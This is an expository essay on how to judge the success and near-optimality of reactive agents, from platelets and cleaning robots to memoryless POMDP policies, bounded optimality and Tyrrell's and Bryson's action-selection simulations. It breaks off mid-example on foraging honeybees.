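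The same sequence can be exposed on a fatty deposit in an artery that has no wound. The platelets then start a clot, which may block the artery. This is their usual response to the marker, but here it is a mistake because it endangers the person instead of preventing blood loss. Hill and colleagues judge such actions by whether they are reliable, accurate, timely and effective. They distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal, so platelets can make mistakes without having beliefs or desires.

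We couldn't find these mistakes by studying the marker's chemistry alone. Hill and colleagues point out that a large change to the marker might leave clotting just as effective, while a small change might make clotting fatal. Timing also depends on what the body needs. An animal that kept eating until the nutrients reached its tissues would eat for hours too long, so its brain uses signals such as stomach stretching to stop it sooner.

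A platelet that joins a clot doesn't return to the blood, but nobody would call that a failure, because the standard is the person's survival, not the platelet's. Anyone who uses survival as a standard therefore has to specify what is supposed to survive.

### Keeping a web of habits going

Much of what an animal does has no noticeable effect on whether it survives. Barandiaran and Rama propose that an animal's habits can maintain themselves in something like the way its body does. Performing a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. Many habits also depend on one another, and Barandiaran and Rama judge behaviour by whether it helps this whole web of habits continue. The transient attractors that they call goals form within the web, as when thirst draws someone towards a drink until they have drunk it.

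Barandiaran and Rama explain failure as a lack of coordination among the things an agent is doing, including between its means and its ends. They don't equate a goal with the state a system ends up in, because a living thing's main goal would then be to die.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants aged 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. On their account, the reaching is no longer coordinated with the goal of finding the toy. Body position also affects the error, and infants who search standing up do much better.

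This account can explain failures that don't threaten anyone's life, but self-maintenance alone isn't always a good standard for habits. Smoking strengthens itself, and a smoker may arrange much of the day around it, but it harms the body. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single isolated habit to a parasite, and a whole web of habits could presumably harm the body too. Their account also helps little with the cleaning robot, because its two rules don't get stronger with use.

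### Better and worse survivors

One way to rank the surviving robots is by how much bad luck they can withstand. Suppose each trip carries a 1 per cent chance of an obstacle that would strand a robot with T = 7 but not one with T = 9. The robot with T = 7 would complete 100 trips with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, while the robot with T = 9 would always complete them. But a robot that never leaves its charger doesn't meet any obstacles, so by this standard it ranks as highly as any robot that cleans.

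The normative field also allows for degrees, but only among agents in trouble. A cell that needs a large increase in food is worse off than one that needs a small increase. Once a cell is in the viable region, the field is zero, and Barandiaran and Egbert say there is nothing it has to do.

A robot usually has to do more than keep running. Engineers call a robot self-sufficient if it can obtain the energy it needs, and a cleaning robot that never leaves its charger meets that definition. McFarland and Bosser, who compare animals, people and robots as systems with several tasks to manage, judge a robot's behaviour by its consequences for the role that people intended the robot to have. By this standard, a cleaning robot has to clean as well as keep itself charged.

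We can treat the owner's patience with the robot as a second essential variable. Suppose patience starts at its maximum of 10 points, falls by 1 every day, and rises by 2 on any day when the robot cleans the floor. The owner throws the robot away when patience reaches zero. A robot that never leaves its charger now lasts 10 days. A robot that cleans every other day lasts indefinitely, because patience rises by 2 and falls by 2 in each pair of days.

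This makes it possible to criticise the idle robot, but a robot that cleans every day still does no better than one that cleans every other day. If the owner buys several robots and keeps only the one that cleans most, survival depends on small differences in performance, as it often does in nature. But the owner has then already ranked the robots by their cleaning, and the top robot survives because of that ranking. To choose among robots that all survive, the owner needs another measure, such as how much of their time they spend working.

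### Animals that die for their offspring

Pacific salmon usually die soon after they spawn. If a salmon's own survival is the standard, its journey upstream is a failure. Hill and colleagues accept that self-sacrifice doesn't serve an animal's own survival, although they oddly include reproduction in a list of goals that keep an organism alive. They suggest that it might serve the survival of a colony instead. Colony survival works fairly well as a standard for honeybees. A colony has to keep its temperature and food stores within limits, so a worker that dies defending it is rather like a platelet in a clot. The standard works less well for salmon, which have no shared body or food store to maintain.

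The offspring's survival might supply the standard instead. Barandiaran notes that a mother who feeds her daughter performs an adaptive function for the daughter, because the food keeps the daughter's essential variables within their limits. The salmon's journey likewise benefits the fish that hatch from its eggs. But we still need a reason to count the offspring's survival as a success for the parent. When a parasite makes the ant climb a blade of grass, the ant also helps the parasite survive, yet few people would say the ant is doing well.

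Selection favoured the salmon's journey because it produced more salmon, whereas it favoured the ant's climb because it produced more parasites. But distinguishing the cases this way relies on functions fixed by history, which the appeal to present survival was supposed to replace. A defender could reply that survival was only meant to be a standard for behaviour such as feeding and avoiding predators. The standard can apply to such behaviour without appealing to history, but then it covers only part of an animal's life.

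### Whether a robot's needs are its own

The same object can be broken for one purpose and work perfectly for another. Barandiaran and Egbert conclude that the norms for artefacts have so far come from the people who design, use or interpret them. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, hold that a robot's goals belong to its designer if the robot can't regenerate its own constitution, however flexibly it behaves. They define an autonomous system as a set of processes that depend on one another and would run down without the organisation they form together.

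The cleaning robot has a loop of this kind, but only a small one. Its charge drives its wheels, its wheels take it to the charger, and the charger restores its charge. The wheels and casing don't need the loop to continue existing. If the battery runs out, the robot can sit on the floor for a year and will probably work again once somebody carries it to the charger. The limit of 1 unit therefore marks only the point where the robot stops working, whereas a moth that runs out of energy dies and its body decays.

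A robot might come closer to having needs of its own without having a living body. Di Paolo and Iizuka think that processes could also sustain themselves at the level of behaviour, and that a designer could create the conditions for such an organisation to form. They warn against confusing a model of autonomy with a real case of it. Barandiaran and Egbert's cell is a computer model, so nothing dies when its A reaches zero.

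None of this affects the calculation for T. An owner who wants the robot to keep running in a room where the charger is up to 6 steps away should set T to at least 7, whether or not the robot has any interest in running. But if the owner moves out and leaves the robot behind, its running down is no longer a failure for anyone, whereas a moth that starves in the same house is still harmed.

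## What does it mean to call a reactive agent near-optimal?

If several cleaning robots all keep themselves running, their owner can rank them by how many steps each one works per charge, then ask how close a robot comes to the best that any robot could do. Engineers and biologists often answer such questions by calling an agent near-optimal, but nobody can check that claim until several details are specified.

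Let U(π, e) be the average score that a policy π earns in an environment e, and let p(e) be the probability that the agent finds itself in e. The expected score of the policy is

J(π) = Σ p(e) U(π, e),

where the sum runs over all the environments. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define the value of an agent in much the same way.

Now let Π be the comparison class, the set of policies against which we judge π, and let J* be the highest expected score of any policy in Π. The policy π is near-optimal if

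J(π) ≥ J* − g,

where g is the gap that we are willing to tolerate. Anyone who calls an agent near-optimal therefore has to name the measure, the environments and their probabilities, the comparison class, and the gap.

Changing the measure alone can reverse a ranking. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, trained a simulated robot without memory to reach a goal in an office, where its sensors gave the right reading only 70 per cent of the time. It reached the goal within 251 steps in 77 per cent of trials, with a median time of 73 steps. A rival method that used memory had a median of 51 steps but succeeded in 58.6 per cent of trials. The robot without memory is the better choice if avoiding failure matters most, and its rival is better if typical speed does.

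### A lucky run and a good policy

J is an average over everything that might happen, so one run can be a poor estimate of it. Suppose an engineer sets the cleaning robot's threshold T to 5. The robot now works for 15 steps before it turns back, but if it is 5 or 6 steps from the charger at that point, it runs out of charge on the way. Assume this happens on one charge in five.

In a demonstration that lasts three charges, the robot with T = 5 has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of getting home every time. If it does, it will have worked 45 steps, while a robot with T = 7 will have worked 39. Anyone who saw only the demonstration would then wrongly choose the robot with T = 5. On average, that robot stops for good on its fifth charge, after 75 steps of work, while the robot with T = 7 works 1,300 steps in 100 charges and is still running.

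McGregor and colleagues stress that a policy covers what an agent would do over any number of trials and with any sequence of readings. An observer sees only some of those trials, so even a long record of success leaves some doubt. A robot that fails on 3 per cent of its charges still has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 in a row. We don't need such a record for the robot with T = 7, because we can show from the size of the room that it always gets home. A good policy can also fail on a particular run. For example, somebody might trip over that robot and break it, but this would give the engineer no reason to change T.

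### How good is a threshold of 8?

The cleaning robot starts with 20 units of charge and works until it has T units left, so it works 20 − T steps per charge. The journey home doesn't count as work. With T = 8, it works 12 steps. The lowest safe threshold is 7, which allows 13 steps. The robot with T = 8 therefore achieves 12/13, or 92 per cent, of the best score possible with a safe fixed threshold.

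A controller that knows it is d steps from the charger can safely wait until it has d + 1 units left, so it works 19 − d steps. If it is 2 steps away when it has to turn back, it can work 17 steps. The reactive agent's 12 steps are only 71 per cent of that.

| Distance from the charger when turning back | Steps worked by a controller that knows the distance | Share reached with T = 8 |
|---|---|---|
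| 6 | 13 | 92% |
| 4 | 15 | 80% |
| 2 | 17 | 71% |

At a distance of 2 steps, the robot with T = 8 falls short by 5 steps. The engineer can recover one of them by changing the threshold. The other four are lost because the robot doesn't know its distance, so recovering them would take a new sensor or some way of keeping track of its movements. With the new sensor, the robot would still be reactive. The wider comparison class differs here in what its members can sense, and they don't need to plan.

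A figure of 92 per cent is near-optimal if the owner tolerates a shortfall of 10 per cent, but not if the owner tolerates only 5. The figure also applies only to rooms where the charger is never more than 6 steps away. In a room where it may be 9 steps away, the lowest safe threshold is 10, and a robot with T = 8 will eventually run down.

The calculation also treats the robot's wandering as given. A robot that never went more than one step from its charger could safely use T = 2 and work 18 steps per charge, more than any robot in the table, but it would clean the same small patch of floor over and over. If the comparison class includes robots like this, the owner needs a better measure, such as the area of floor that ends up clean.

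### States that look alike

A reactive agent has special difficulty when two situations give it the same sensor reading but call for different actions. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a small example with two states, which look identical to the agent, and two actions, A and B. A is right in one state and B in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and takes the agent to the other state. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

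Suppose R = 1 and each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as one received a step earlier. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step then has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| Agent | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which state it is in | +1 every time | 10 |
| Remembers its last action and alternates, starting with the right one | +1 every time | 10 |
| Alternates, starting with the wrong one | −1, then +1 every time | 8 |
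| Flips a coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, from the better starting state | +1, then −1 every time | −8 |
| Always takes the same action, from the worse starting state | −1 every time | −10 |

The agent that always takes the same action does badly because taking A always leads to the state where B is right, and taking B always leads to the state where A is right. After the first step, then, an action is right exactly when it differs from the previous one. An agent with memory can alternate between A and B, but an agent that follows a fixed rule and always sees the same reading has to repeat its action.

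Suppose instead that the agent chooses A with probability p at every step. Two successive choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest, at 1/2, when p is 1/2. The coin-flipper is therefore right half the time, and its gains and losses cancel out. Chance helps because it occasionally produces the alternation that an agent with memory would produce deliberately. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes this more generally as simulating memory by randomisation, to a certain extent. Here it recovers 8 points of the 18 that separate the best fixed rule from an agent that knows its state. (The absent-minded driver gained from chance for the same reason.)

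Whether an agent is near-optimal also depends on the definition of "memoryless". An agent with a clock could score at least 8 by taking A on even steps and B on odd ones, without remembering anything it had seen or done. Singh and colleagues exclude such policies because knowing the time is a form of memory. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, let the rule change from step to step and still call the policy memoryless. An agent that scores 0 on this problem is close to the best possible under the stricter definition, but at least 8 points short of it under the looser one.

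### How much does a lack of memory cost?

Singh and colleagues point out that increasing R can make the loss arbitrarily large. That is true of the absolute loss, but setting R = 100 only multiplies every score in the table by 100, and the agents behave exactly as before. The example shows that a memoryless agent can do much worse than one with memory, but not how often this happens.

Loch and Singh describe a more ordinary case that Michael Littman studied in 1994. An agent has to reach a goal in a 9-by-6 grid with some obstacles. It senses only the eight squares around it, so different places often look the same. An agent that knows its position needs a total of 404 steps to reach the goal once from each of the 46 possible starting squares. The best memoryless policy needs 416, only 3 per cent more.

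Memory would hardly help here, because an agent with a perfect memory of its readings can't do better than one that knows exactly where it is. Its best total is therefore between 404 and 416. We often can't find the best policy with memory. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011), no method can find it exactly in every case. But we can still call an agent near-optimal if its score is close to a number that the best score can't exceed.

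Finding the best memoryless policy can be hard too. Littman's agent has 30 different readings and 4 actions, so there are 4³⁰ fixed rules, or about a billion billion. He searched them with a branch-and-bound method, which discards whole groups of rules once it is clear that none of them can be the best. Vlassis and colleagues credit him with helping to show that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Particular cases may still be easy. Loch and Singh found the same 416-step policy with a standard learning algorithm that improved its estimates by trial and error.

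On another grid, with 11 squares, Loch and Singh found that an agent did much worse without memory. The agent senses only whether there is a wall immediately to its left or right, except at the goal and at a penalty square. The square beside the penalty looks the same to it as two others, and the safe action there is to go north. An agent without memory therefore has to go north in all three, so in the top left corner it keeps bumping into the wall until it happens to slip sideways. Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 fixed rules, and the best averaged 0.024 points per step. When the agent could also use its previous reading, the best rule averaged 0.1124, more than four times as much.

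Remembering a single reading made most of the difference, so comparing reactive agents only with agents that have unlimited memory would be a mistake. *My Brain is Full* (2013) explains that an agent with a fixed number of memory states is equivalent to a memoryless agent in an enlarged problem, where the contents of its memory count as part of the situation. Researchers can therefore add memory a little at a time and measure how much each addition improves performance.

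For a broader estimate, van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a benchmark study by Cohen and Parmentier. Its memoryless policies came within 20 per cent of the best possible score on 60 per cent of a large set of problems, and missed that target on the rest. The claim is well specified because it gives the gap and the comparison class, and anyone can look up the problems. The same study raised doubts about how often random policies beat fixed ones, and van Zuijlen and Antunes suspect that this depends on how the readings are related to the states. An agent may not need much randomness, since *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that there is always an optimal memoryless policy whose randomness is limited.

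### Why percentages can mislead

People usually report near-optimality as a percentage of the best score, but that percentage depends on where the zero of the scale is. In the two-state problem, suppose we add 1 to every reward, so that the right action earns 2 and the wrong one earns 0. Every agent's total goes up by 10, which changes the percentages even though the agents behave as before and keep the same ranking. Vlassis and colleagues note that shifting or rescaling all the costs in such a problem doesn't affect which policy is best.

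| Agent | Original total | Share of the best | Total after adding 1 | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its state | 10 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0% | 10 | 50% |
| Best fixed rule | −8 | −80% | 2 | 10% |

Adding 9 to every reward would raise the coin-flipper's score to 90 per cent. Percentages are reliable only when zero has a meaning of its own. When the score counts steps worked, for example, zero means the robot has done no work.

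A common remedy is to measure each policy from a baseline policy b:

N(π) = (J(π) − J(b)) / (J* − J(b)).

The baseline scores 0 and the best policy in the class scores 1. A constant added to every total cancels in both differences, and a change of units cancels in the division. With the coin-flipper as the baseline, the best fixed rule scores (−8 − 0)/(10 − 0) = −0.8 under the original rewards and (2 − 10)/(20 − 10) = −0.8 under the new ones.

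The baseline must then be stated too. Against a robot that never leaves its charger, the cleaning robot with T = 8 still reaches 92 per cent of the best fixed threshold's score. Against a competitor's robot with T = 10, which works 10 steps, it scores (12 − 10)/(13 − 10), or 67 per cent. If the baseline is already as good as the best policy, the formula divides by zero. The robot in the cupboard is roughly in this situation, and no formula could make its environment a useful test.

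Even with normalising, some changes to the rewards can alter which policy is best. In Littman's grid, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. Adding 2 points to every step means it gains 1 point per step instead, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Adding a constant is harmless only when the policy can't affect how many times the agent receives it.

### The best program that the machine can run

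So far the comparison classes have differed in what an agent can sense and remember, but they can also differ in how much computing time it has. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess program that works out the best move in every position but is still a bad player, because it takes so long that it loses on time.

Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs instead of individual moves. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest expected score of all the programs its machine can run. The designer fixes the machine, the environments and the measure, and the machine determines which programs are compared. The standard doesn't require the agent to reason, and Russell and Subramanian explicitly allow designs like Brooks's that don't use reasoning.

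Their simplest example shows why a quick response may be preferable to a better but slower one. An agent has three procedures for choosing an action, and a deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If no procedure has finished by then, the agent scores nothing.

| Procedure | Time needed | Quality of its action | Chance of finishing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
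| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The slow procedure chooses the best actions but isn't the best one to run. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one also scores 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. If the deadline always came at 4 seconds, only the quick procedure would finish, and a machine that used it would be bounded-optimal.

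Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. By this standard, the single network falls about 7 per cent short of what the same machine can do.

When a machine has to learn its procedures from experience, we can't be certain how large the gap is. Russell and Subramanian prove that the learned program falls short of the best one by at most

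ε + 2ε_q, with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q).

Here ε is how far each learned procedure may fall short of the best of its kind, and ε_q is how far off the estimate of its quality may be. The chances that these limits fail are δ and δ_q respectively, and m is the number of procedures in the best program. ε_q counts twice because the estimate may be too high for a poor program and too low for a good one. With ε = 0.01, ε_q = 0.02, m = 3 and δ = δ_q = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.05 with probability above 94 per cent.

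They also measure a program's shortfall by how much extra hardware would make up for it. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster or larger by some fixed factor, it does at least as well in complex environments as any program does on the original machine. This standard is much looser and may be easier to meet. If a program meets it, an engineer can conclude that the program needs a better computer more than it needs a redesign.

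Das, a computer scientist who favours bounded optimality as a design goal, identifies two difficulties with it. It isn't obvious which problems we should expect the agent to face, and even when we know, finding the best program is usually intractable. The intractability limits who can use the standard more than it undermines the standard, because we may be able to show that a simple program is close to an upper limit without finding the best program, as with Littman's 416 steps. The difficulty of choosing the expected problems is more serious, because a different choice may make a different program the best one.

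### Catching a ball

In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd and their colleagues call a simple rule ecologically rational to the extent that it fits the structure of the environment where an agent uses it. A rule can ignore most of the available information and still work well if the environment makes that information unnecessary.

Gigerenzer's favourite example is the gaze rule for catching a ball that is already high in the air. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. If the ball is at height h above the player's eyes and at a horizontal distance x, the angle θ satisfies

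tan θ = h/x.

When θ stays constant, h/x does too, so x must shrink to zero as h does. At 45 degrees, for instance, a ball 20 metres up is 20 metres away horizontally, and a ball 2 metres up is 2 metres away. The player therefore reaches the ball as it comes down, without working out where it will land. The player does not need to store the angle either, only to sense whether it is changing, and to speed up if it is falling and slow down if it is rising.

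How good this rule is depends on the same details as before. If the measure is the number of catches, the rule may do as well as a perfect calculation of the landing point. If players get extra credit for arriving early, a player who could make that calculation would do better, because the gaze rule brings the player and the ball together only at the end. The environment also matters, because keeping the angle constant while a ball is still rising would make the player back away from it. When a ball is so far away that nobody could run fast enough to reach it, a missed catch is no evidence against the rule, since every policy available to that player would also have failed.

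Ecological rationality is usually a weaker claim than bounded optimality. A researcher can support it by comparing a rule with some plausible rivals in a particular environment, without showing that no better rule exists. Gigerenzer and Todd see this as an advantage, because they doubt that optimisation is a realistic standard for creatures with little time and knowledge. But the researcher still has to specify the environment in which the rule is judged, since the insects' habit of turning their backs to the brightest light works very well under the open sky but very badly in a garden with a lamp.

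### Can a narrow comparison class make anything optimal?

Anyone who chooses the comparison class can make any policy optimal, even in its real environment and on a sensible measure, by including only that policy. The cleaning robot whose engineer mistyped T as 2 is optimal among robots with T = 2, although it usually runs out of charge on the way home. By contrast, McGregor and colleagues could make every deterministic policy uniquely optimal by inventing an environment for it.

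This is a good objection to calling an agent optimal without naming the class. It is weaker once the class is named, because we can then ask why anyone should care about that class. Nobody has to choose among robots that all have T = 2, but an engineer who can change only T has a reason to compare thresholds. A manufacturer designing next year's model can also change the sensors, so the controller that knows its distance belongs in the comparison. A buyer should compare robots on sale at a similar price.

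Some narrow comparison classes are useful for a limited purpose. Van Zuijlen and Antunes's algorithm changes the rule for one time step at a time and stops when no such change would improve the expected score. They accurately call the result locally optimal, but it may be far from the best policy. Suppose an agent chooses between a left and a right button twice, and can't tell the second time which one it pressed first. Pressing left twice earns 5 points, pressing right twice earns 10, and pressing one of each earns nothing. Pressing left twice is locally optimal because changing either press alone reduces the score to zero, yet it earns only half the points available.

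Bounded optimality is open to the objection as well. If a machine is so limited that it can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal however badly it performs. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program if the environment and the machine were both nontrivial and the extra speed it needed wasn't enormous. They don't say exactly what counts as nontrivial, so readers have to judge that for themselves. Even with the very limited machine, though, the owner can learn from the verdict that reprogramming won't help and that any improvement has to come from new hardware.

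Adding policies to a comparison class can never lower the best score in it, so a robot's gap can only stay the same or grow as the class gets wider. A manufacturer who reports the 92 per cent without the 71 per cent is hiding how much a distance sensor would add. There is little point in widening the class forever, though, because any cleaning robot will look poor beside one that is told in advance where all the dirt will fall. No engineer could use that comparison to build a better robot.

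## How has the success of reactive agents been measured, and what did the tests find?

Researchers who test reactive agents have to choose a measure of success, test environments and other agents to compare against, usually without knowing the best possible score. A few experiments report enough detail to show how much those choices affected the results.

### An animal with thirteen problems

Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, compared rival theories of how an animal decides what to do next. He built a simulated world, divided into squares, for a small male animal with thirteen problems to manage, including eating, drinking, keeping clean, staying at a tolerable temperature, watching for predators, escaping them, and getting back to its den before dark. At each step it takes one of 35 actions. Its senses are often inaccurate, and at night it can't see at all.

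None of the methods tested learns from its results or follows a long-term plan, but the simulation keeps an imperfect memory of where food, water and the den are, and supplies it to every method. The score is the number of times the animal mates before it dies.

| Method | How the animal chooses | Matings, standard world | Matings, average of four worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy | Every need rates the actions, and the best combined rating wins | 8.09 | 8.31 |
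| Drives | The most pressing need picks the action | 6.44 | 6.23 |
| Decision hierarchy | The animal settles on a need, then on a way of meeting it, then on an action | 6.69 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | An urge builds up over time and drains when the animal acts on it | 2.39 | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | Activation spreads among possible actions until one wins | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Tyrrell's own extension of a robot controller by Rosenblatt and Payton won. Its advantage is that it can compromise. If there is food to the west and a hazard nearby, it can pick a direction that leads to the food and away from the hazard, whereas a method that handles one need at a time may pick one that suits only that need. The reservoirs did badly partly because the urge to drink stopped matching the animal's actual shortage of water.

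Luck matters a great deal in this world. The animal may be born with most of the water far from its den, for instance. With the drives method, the standard deviation of a single life's score was 6.42, almost as large as the mean. Tyrrell therefore worked out how many lives he had to simulate to be 95 per cent sure that the measured average was within 5 per cent of the true one:

n > σ² / (0.0255μ)².

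Here μ is the mean score and σ² its variance. With μ = 6.44 and σ² = 41.19, n is about 1,500, and he ran about 1,650 lives for each method in each world. The gap between 8.09 and 6.44 is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between drives and the decision hierarchy could be due to chance, and their order reverses when we average over the four worlds.

However, a large sample doesn't make a comparison fair. The first version of the winning method scored zero every time because it didn't favour eating the food in front of it over setting off towards something else. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded, with great statistical confidence, that the idea was hopeless. Tyrrell tuned every method by hand and spent about the same time on each, but he couldn't guarantee that any of them was at its best. He compares his simulation to a canary in a coal mine, which gives a warning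 but not proof. He trusts a difference in scores only after tracing it to a feature of the design that would matter in other worlds too. That seems the right policy, though it works only if the researcher can find the cause.

### Matings as a stand-in for fitness

Counting matings is a substitute for measuring what selection favours, which includes the reproduction of relatives. Tyrrell left relatives out because he would have had to invent a number for how much the animal helped them and assume how they behaved, in a program meant to test behaviour. He instead simulated a solitary male that doesn't care for its young, for which the substitute is reasonable. He mentions snakes, hedgehogs and tigers as animals that seldom meet others of their kind. We can therefore learn little about social animals from his results. A mating also counts the same whether or not any offspring would survive,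 and the score isn't reduced for the nervous tissue that a complicated method would need.

A great advantage of the measure is that nobody has to decide how many drinks an hour of grooming is worth, because drinking and grooming count only through their effect on later matings. Researchers can even find the best balance between mating and staying alive by experiment. Tyrrell varied how readily the drives animal attended to mating and found that it did best when it spent about 14 per cent of its time on mating. Animals that spent more died young, while those that spent less lived longer but seldom mated.

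The best possible score on this measure is unknown, because the simulated world has something like 10¹⁰⁰ states and nobody can calculate the optimal action in each. The free-flow hierarchy was the best of five methods, but the result doesn't show whether it was near-optimal.

### A better agent in the same worlds

One way to find out that a score isn't close to the best is to beat it. Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, put an agent of her own into Tyrrell's simulation. It works from a ranked list of drives, such as fleeing, mating and feeding, and attends to the highest-ranked one whose trigger is active. While it is fleeing, it ignores food. (Her design also allows a plan to include a test for whether its task is complete, which is closer to a stored goal than anything in a simple reflex.)

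Both agents ran in Tyrrell's four worlds, and then in versions with much less food. The scores are again average matings per life.

| World | Bryson's agent | Tyrrell's best | Bryson's, scarce food | Tyrrell's, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered effects of actions | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

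According to Bryson, Tyrrell had recommended his method as nearly optimal, but her result shows that his agent achieves at most 89 per cent of the best possible score in the standard world, and at most 84 per cent with poorer navigation. Her own agent achieves at most 84 per cent in the last world. The true percentages could be much lower, because someone may yet build a better agent.

Averaged over the four original worlds, the difference between the agents wasn't statistically significant. That average gives each world equal weight, which nobody has justified. Bryson's agent would have the higher expected score if worlds with altered effects of actions made up less than about 31 per cent of cases and the other three kinds shared the rest equally. Testing in several worlds is better than relying on one, and here it revealed a reversal that the standard world alone would have hidden. But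 someone still has to decide how common each kind of world is, because these simulated worlds have no natural frequencies.

The way Bryson improved her agent also affects how much we can conclude. She tried random values for six of its thresholds in 4,400 trials, then ran each of the few best settings another 800 times. The extra runs were sensible because a setting that comes top in so many trials has probably been lucky, and fresh runs remove that luck. The best setting raised the average score by 25 per cent. She then saw that the agent was losing in the fourth world and read the simulator's code to find out why. Before the final tests, she changed how the agent fed and fled.

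The final scores therefore come from worlds whose results had already influenced the design. More runs in the same worlds can't correct for this, because the agent may suit those worlds in particular, so it has to be tested in new ones. The versions with scarce food come closer to a fair test. There her agent averaged 8.3 matings against 6.1 for Tyrrell's, a significant difference. Still, these were the old worlds with less food, and she ran Tyrrell's code as he had left it, tuned for plentiful food. Once a designer has studied the results from a new world and made changes, the next test needs another new world.

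Bryson would add that she was partly testing ease of tuning. Her agent had 26 thresholds, while its rival had 264 weights, and she wrote it in about six days. She argues that ignoring some information makes an agent easier to design well. The scores are better evidence for that claim than for the claim that ignoring information is best when both designers have unlimited time.

### How much credit belongs to the world?

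A high score means little if almost any policy would have got it, as with the robot in the cupboard. Tyrrell checked for this before comparing anything. He measured the share of its time that the drives animal needed to spend on each problem to keep the harm small. Even without mating, the shares added up to 109 per cent, so the animal had to choose which problems to deal with. He also added random noise to the strengths of its drives. The more noise he added, the fewer times the animal mated, which is good evidence that its choices affected the score.

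Bryson's first agent provided another check, more or less by accident. It only pursued mates, ignoring food, water and predators. It lived for less than half a day on average, yet mated slightly more than twice. Lorenz's reservoirs, which also handled hunger and thirst, scored only 2.39 in the standard world, and Maes's network did far worse than Bryson's agent.

Anyone who reports how far an agent beats a baseline should therefore choose a strong baseline. An agent that acts at random would probably mate less often than one that chases mates, so using it as the baseline would make every method look more impressive. Even a good baseline shows only how much a crude policy can achieve, not how much the best agent tested could be improved on.

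The mate-chaser also shows why trial length matters. It might well have ranked near the top if the experiment had ended at noon on the first day. Tyrrell avoided choosing a length by running each trial until the animal died. That works for animals, but many robots have no natural end point.

### Ten minutes of robot soccer

In soccer, the rules define success. In *Reactive Deliberation*, Sahota had two radio-controlled toy cars play each other for ten minutes at a time on a pitch about 2.4 metres long. His main controller contains several modules, each with a goal such as shooting or defending the net. Each module works out an action and bids an estimate of its usefulness, and the car follows the highest bid. Because the modules represent goals and plan their actions, the controller is not strictly reactive. The experiment tested how often such a robot needs to reconsider what it is doing.

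Sahota compared the main controller with two simpler ones. The "half-wit" used the same modules but considered alternatives only when its current action had finished or run out of time. The "no-wit" switched between attack and defence on a fixed timer. The main controller beat the half-wit 7–4 and the no-wit 11–1, and the half-wit beat the no-wit 6–3. He concluded that frequent reconsideration is critical in a changing environment.

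But he also had each controller play a copy of itself, and one no-wit beat the other 8–2, a bigger margin than the 7–4 result behind his main conclusion. If each goal were equally likely to go to either side, regardless of earlier goals, a given side would score at least 7 of 11 goals about 27 per cent of the time, but at least 11 of 12 only 0.3 per cent of the time. The 11–1 result is therefore good evidence that taking account of the state of the game helps, but the 7–4 result is weak evidence that doing so continually helps.

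Sahota acknowledges that chance plays a part and says that longer games would give a better estimate. If goals continued at a ratio of 7 to 4, it would take about 52 goals, or nearly five games, to rule out luck by the usual 5 per cent standard. A longer trial can also reverse a ranking, as it did for the cleaning robots with thresholds of 5 and 7. A trial of any length reveals little about accidents that happen, on average, less than once in that time.

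He also acknowledges a limitation, that one person designed the controllers and ran the tests. He reduced the problem by building the weaker controllers from parts of the strongest one, so better shooting code could not explain the result. But he had adjusted the bids over many games to get the behaviour he wanted. If he did most of this with the main controller, the half-wit was using bids tuned for a rival.

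### Honeybees that fly home part full

Biologists have to choose how to measure an animal's success, and their choice can decide whether the animal seems to be doing well. A foraging honeybee carries nectar home in her crop, and she often leaves the flowers before it is full. If success is measured as net energy gained per unit of time, she should have kept collecting. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, found that the bees do well by a different measure, energy gained per unit of energy used. Nectar is heavy, so the more she carries, the more energy the rest of the trip takes.

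A hypothetical bee illustrates the conflict. She flies 5 minutes each way between the hive and the flowers. Each flower takes 1 minute and gives 10 units of energy, and her crop holds the nectar from 40 flowers. Each minute away from the hive, she uses 1 unit of energy plus 0.05 units for each flower's nectar she is carrying.

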